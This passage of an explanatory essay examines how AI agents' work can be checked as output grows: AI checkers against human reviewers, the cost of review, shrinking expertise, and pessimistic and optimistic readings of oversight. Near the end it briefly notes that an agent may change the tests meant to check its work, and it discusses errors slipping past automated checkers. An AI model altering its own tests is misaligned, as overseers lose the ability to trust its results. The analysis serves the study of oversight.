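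People also share blind spots with each other, and human reviewers are often a weak alternative. Anthropic's automated check, for example, stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than its human testers did. An AI checker can therefore be much better than the person it replaces, even if it shares some blind spots with the agent it checks.

The comparison with factories is also too gloomy because an agent, unlike a lathe, can help check the work. It can write tests, look for flaws in another agent's work and prove properties of its code. The computing power that doubles the output can also double the checking. If AI reviewers clear 95% of the engineer's 424 hours of reading as not worth a person's time, the remaining 21 hours fit into about half a week. To keep the human work constant, the reviewers must clear 97.5% if output doubles and 99.4% after three doublings. Whether this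 is safe depends on how many serious errors are in the work they clear.

### Where future checkers will come from

If agents do the simple tasks that beginners used to learn from, the supply of experts eventually shrinks, as Hochstein warned. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. In their model, the long-run stock of expertise is

(hands-on work + deliberate practice) / rate at which expertise is lost.

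If automation removes half of the hands-on work and nobody adds practice to replace it, expertise eventually halves. Verification then costs twice as much at unchanged wages. If retirement and forgetting remove 5% of expertise each year, expertise takes 14 years to fall halfway to its new level. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves their wages immediately and may not notice the cost for a decade. That cost may fall on another firm, because trained people change jobs.

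Experts who check agents' work leave a record of corrections that developers can use to train better agents. Catalini and colleagues see this as a trap for the experts, because it makes their skills less valuable. It may still benefit society if the agents then need less checking.

Existing experts may lose skills too, although the evidence is disputed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* discusses a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. Before AI assistance became routine, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations done without AI. Afterward, they found one in 22.4%. But the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' performance did not fall significantly. Pilots who rely on automation mostly keep their manual skills but get worse at noticing and diagnosing failures, which a checker needs to do well. However,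 reviews of dozens of classroom studies found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills.

AI could also train new experts. In MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), Catalini expects practice with AI to compress years of work experience into months for some people, but offers no measurements. Catalini and colleagues also point out that AI can learn any task that people can simulate perfectly, so simulated practice cannot prepare people for problems nobody has yet understood.

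A firm can preserve some expertise by paying employees to practice on work that agents could do, even though this adds no output. If five junior employees each spend one day a week this way, the firm gives up the equivalent of one full-time employee. The wages for that time are part of the cost of oversight, and they may be a modest price if each of the five later supervises the work of many agents.

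### Pessimistic and optimistic readings

On the pessimistic reading, people lose control of quality without noticing. Output grows with computing power, people read a shrinking share of it, and AI checkers review the rest. The remaining errors are those the checkers cannot detect, so the reported error rate stays low. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing finished output, and that most organisations cannot afford to test everything an agent might do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can become overwhelmed long before a failure reveals it. Meanwhile, the experts who could find the hidden errors retire, and firms that pay for careful checks lose business to firms that do not. By the time a serious failure shows that the checks were inadequate, few people may be able to fix them.

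On the optimistic view, trying to read everything an agent produces was never sensible. Early programmers wrote machine instructions by hand. Ferris and Bonilla recount that after FORTRAN began generating these instructions automatically in the 1950s, checking each one became less practical, and engineers relied more on test suites, proofs and comparisons between compilers. Software became far more capable as a result. Agents can now do most of the testing and proving themselves, leaving people to state what they want and decide what to release. Since tired human reviewers miss so much, replacing them with better automated checks could reduce labour and errors.

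Ferris and Bonilla also note that the comparison with compilers is limited, because a compiler translates exact instructions, while an agent has to guess what its user meant and may change the tests that are supposed to check its work. The optimistic reading is therefore strongest where people can say exactly what they want and an independent program can test the result, as with much software and mathematics. The pessimistic reading is stronger for work such as strategy, policy and research, where errors may take years to appear and a convincing answer is easier to produce than a correct one.

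A firm can test which reading fits its own work by asking its best experts to review a random sample of results that passed every automated check, giving them enough time to redo the reasoning. If they find no serious error in 300 results, the true rate of serious errors among such results is probably below 1%. At two hours each, the reviews would take one person 15 weeks, and the firm would have to repeat at least some of them whenever it changes the model.
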